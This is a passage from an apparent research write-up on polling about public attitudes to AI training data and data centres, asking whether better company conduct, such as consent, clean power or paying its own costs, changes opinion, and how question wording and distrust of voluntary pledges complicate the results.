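We know less about whether better conduct by AI companies would change opinions of AI training than of data centres. Creators attach conditions to their consent, and only 48% of the writers in the ALCS survey would be happy to support a licence for training, even one from a body that exists to pay them. Among the wider public, the best available evidence comes from Blue Rose's tests of messages for candidates for governor. One message said that AI systems copy artists' work without consent or pay, and promised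 to require permission and compensation. It raised support by 1.3 points, placing it at the 69th percentile of messages. Two messages attacking data centres and the technology companies behind them raised support by 0.6 points each, at about the 30th percentile.

The differences are small, and the message about artists also said that machines shouldn't replace human creativity. Voters who liked it may have been responding to the threat to artists' jobs, the lack of payment or both.

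### What makes the distinction easier or harder?

People learn little about AI companies' conduct from using AI. They can find out whether a chatbot is helpful or unreliable, but not where its training data came from or how its data centre affects a town. This may be why the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI than non-users but about as likely to oppose a local data centre.

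People who have heard more about local data centre projects are more hostile to them, but they still respond to better conduct. In rural counties where data centres have been contested, 54% of Global Strategy Group's respondents were hearing a lot or some about local projects, compared with 35% nationally. Data centres had a net rating of −12 there and +4 nationally. But a majority of these rural voters would support a local data centre that ran on clean energy. The poll interviewed 272 people in those counties, so the margin of error there is about six points.

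Party affects which kinds of better conduct people value. The AIPI guardrails reduced support for a ban by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, but clean power mattered far more to Harris's voters than to Trump's. The White House pledge was more popular with Trump's voters, 68% of whom supported it, compared with 48% of Harris's. The Rainey Center's question introduced it as President Trump's announcement, so some people were probably judging the president rather than the promise to pay for electricity.

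Question wording can make people look more or less willing to separate the harms of AI from the conduct of AI companies. Blue Rose found 31% in favour of an AI data centre near their community that ran on coal or gas. When it asked about AI data centres "close to where people live" without naming a power source, only 24% were in favour, including 8% who didn't want one near them. Hardly anyone would prefer a data centre because it burns coal, so the gap came from the different question formats or from differences between the samples. A remedy can therefore appear to raise support when the pollster has only changed the question.

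In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. People in this last group may be separating things they like about AI from things they don't, but their answer doesn't show what those things are.

People also judge a data centre by who gains and who pays. In the Blue Rose survey, 49% thought data centres often get tax breaks without giving communities enough in return, and only 16% thought they bring in revenue that lowers residents' taxes. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that the most appealing approach to building more data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. This already looked like the popular position in December 2025, before opposition peaked.

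Complaints about company conduct and about harm seem to carry similar weight when people are shown both. Blue Rose showed people pairs of concerns about data centres and asked which was worse. Higher utility bills won 64% of their matchups, and power cuts won 59%. Companies pressing local governments to give up public land or farmland won 60%, and approval without meaningful input from residents won 58%.

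### Would people notice better conduct, and believe it?

People can't credit companies for good conduct they haven't heard about. In May, more than two months after technology companies signed the White House pledge, only 9% of voters told the Rainey Center they had heard about the signing. Some others may have chosen a separate option, that they had heard something but didn't know the details.

People who learn of a promise may still not trust it. Only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it law. AIPI similarly found that 62% chose government-led safety standards, while 24% chose standards that companies set and check themselves. In Third Way's focus group, most people found Sam Altman's testimony on the benefits of AI unpersuasive, and Sagatelova and Becker quote one of them as saying, "He's selling his own medicine".

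This scepticism makes it difficult to count the people who object to companies' conduct. Suppose a resident opposes a data centre because companies have broken promises before. If the company promises that the centre will be quiet, run on clean power and pay all its own costs, and the resident still says no, a pollster would probably conclude that the resident objects to AI or to the building, even though the objection is entirely to conduct.
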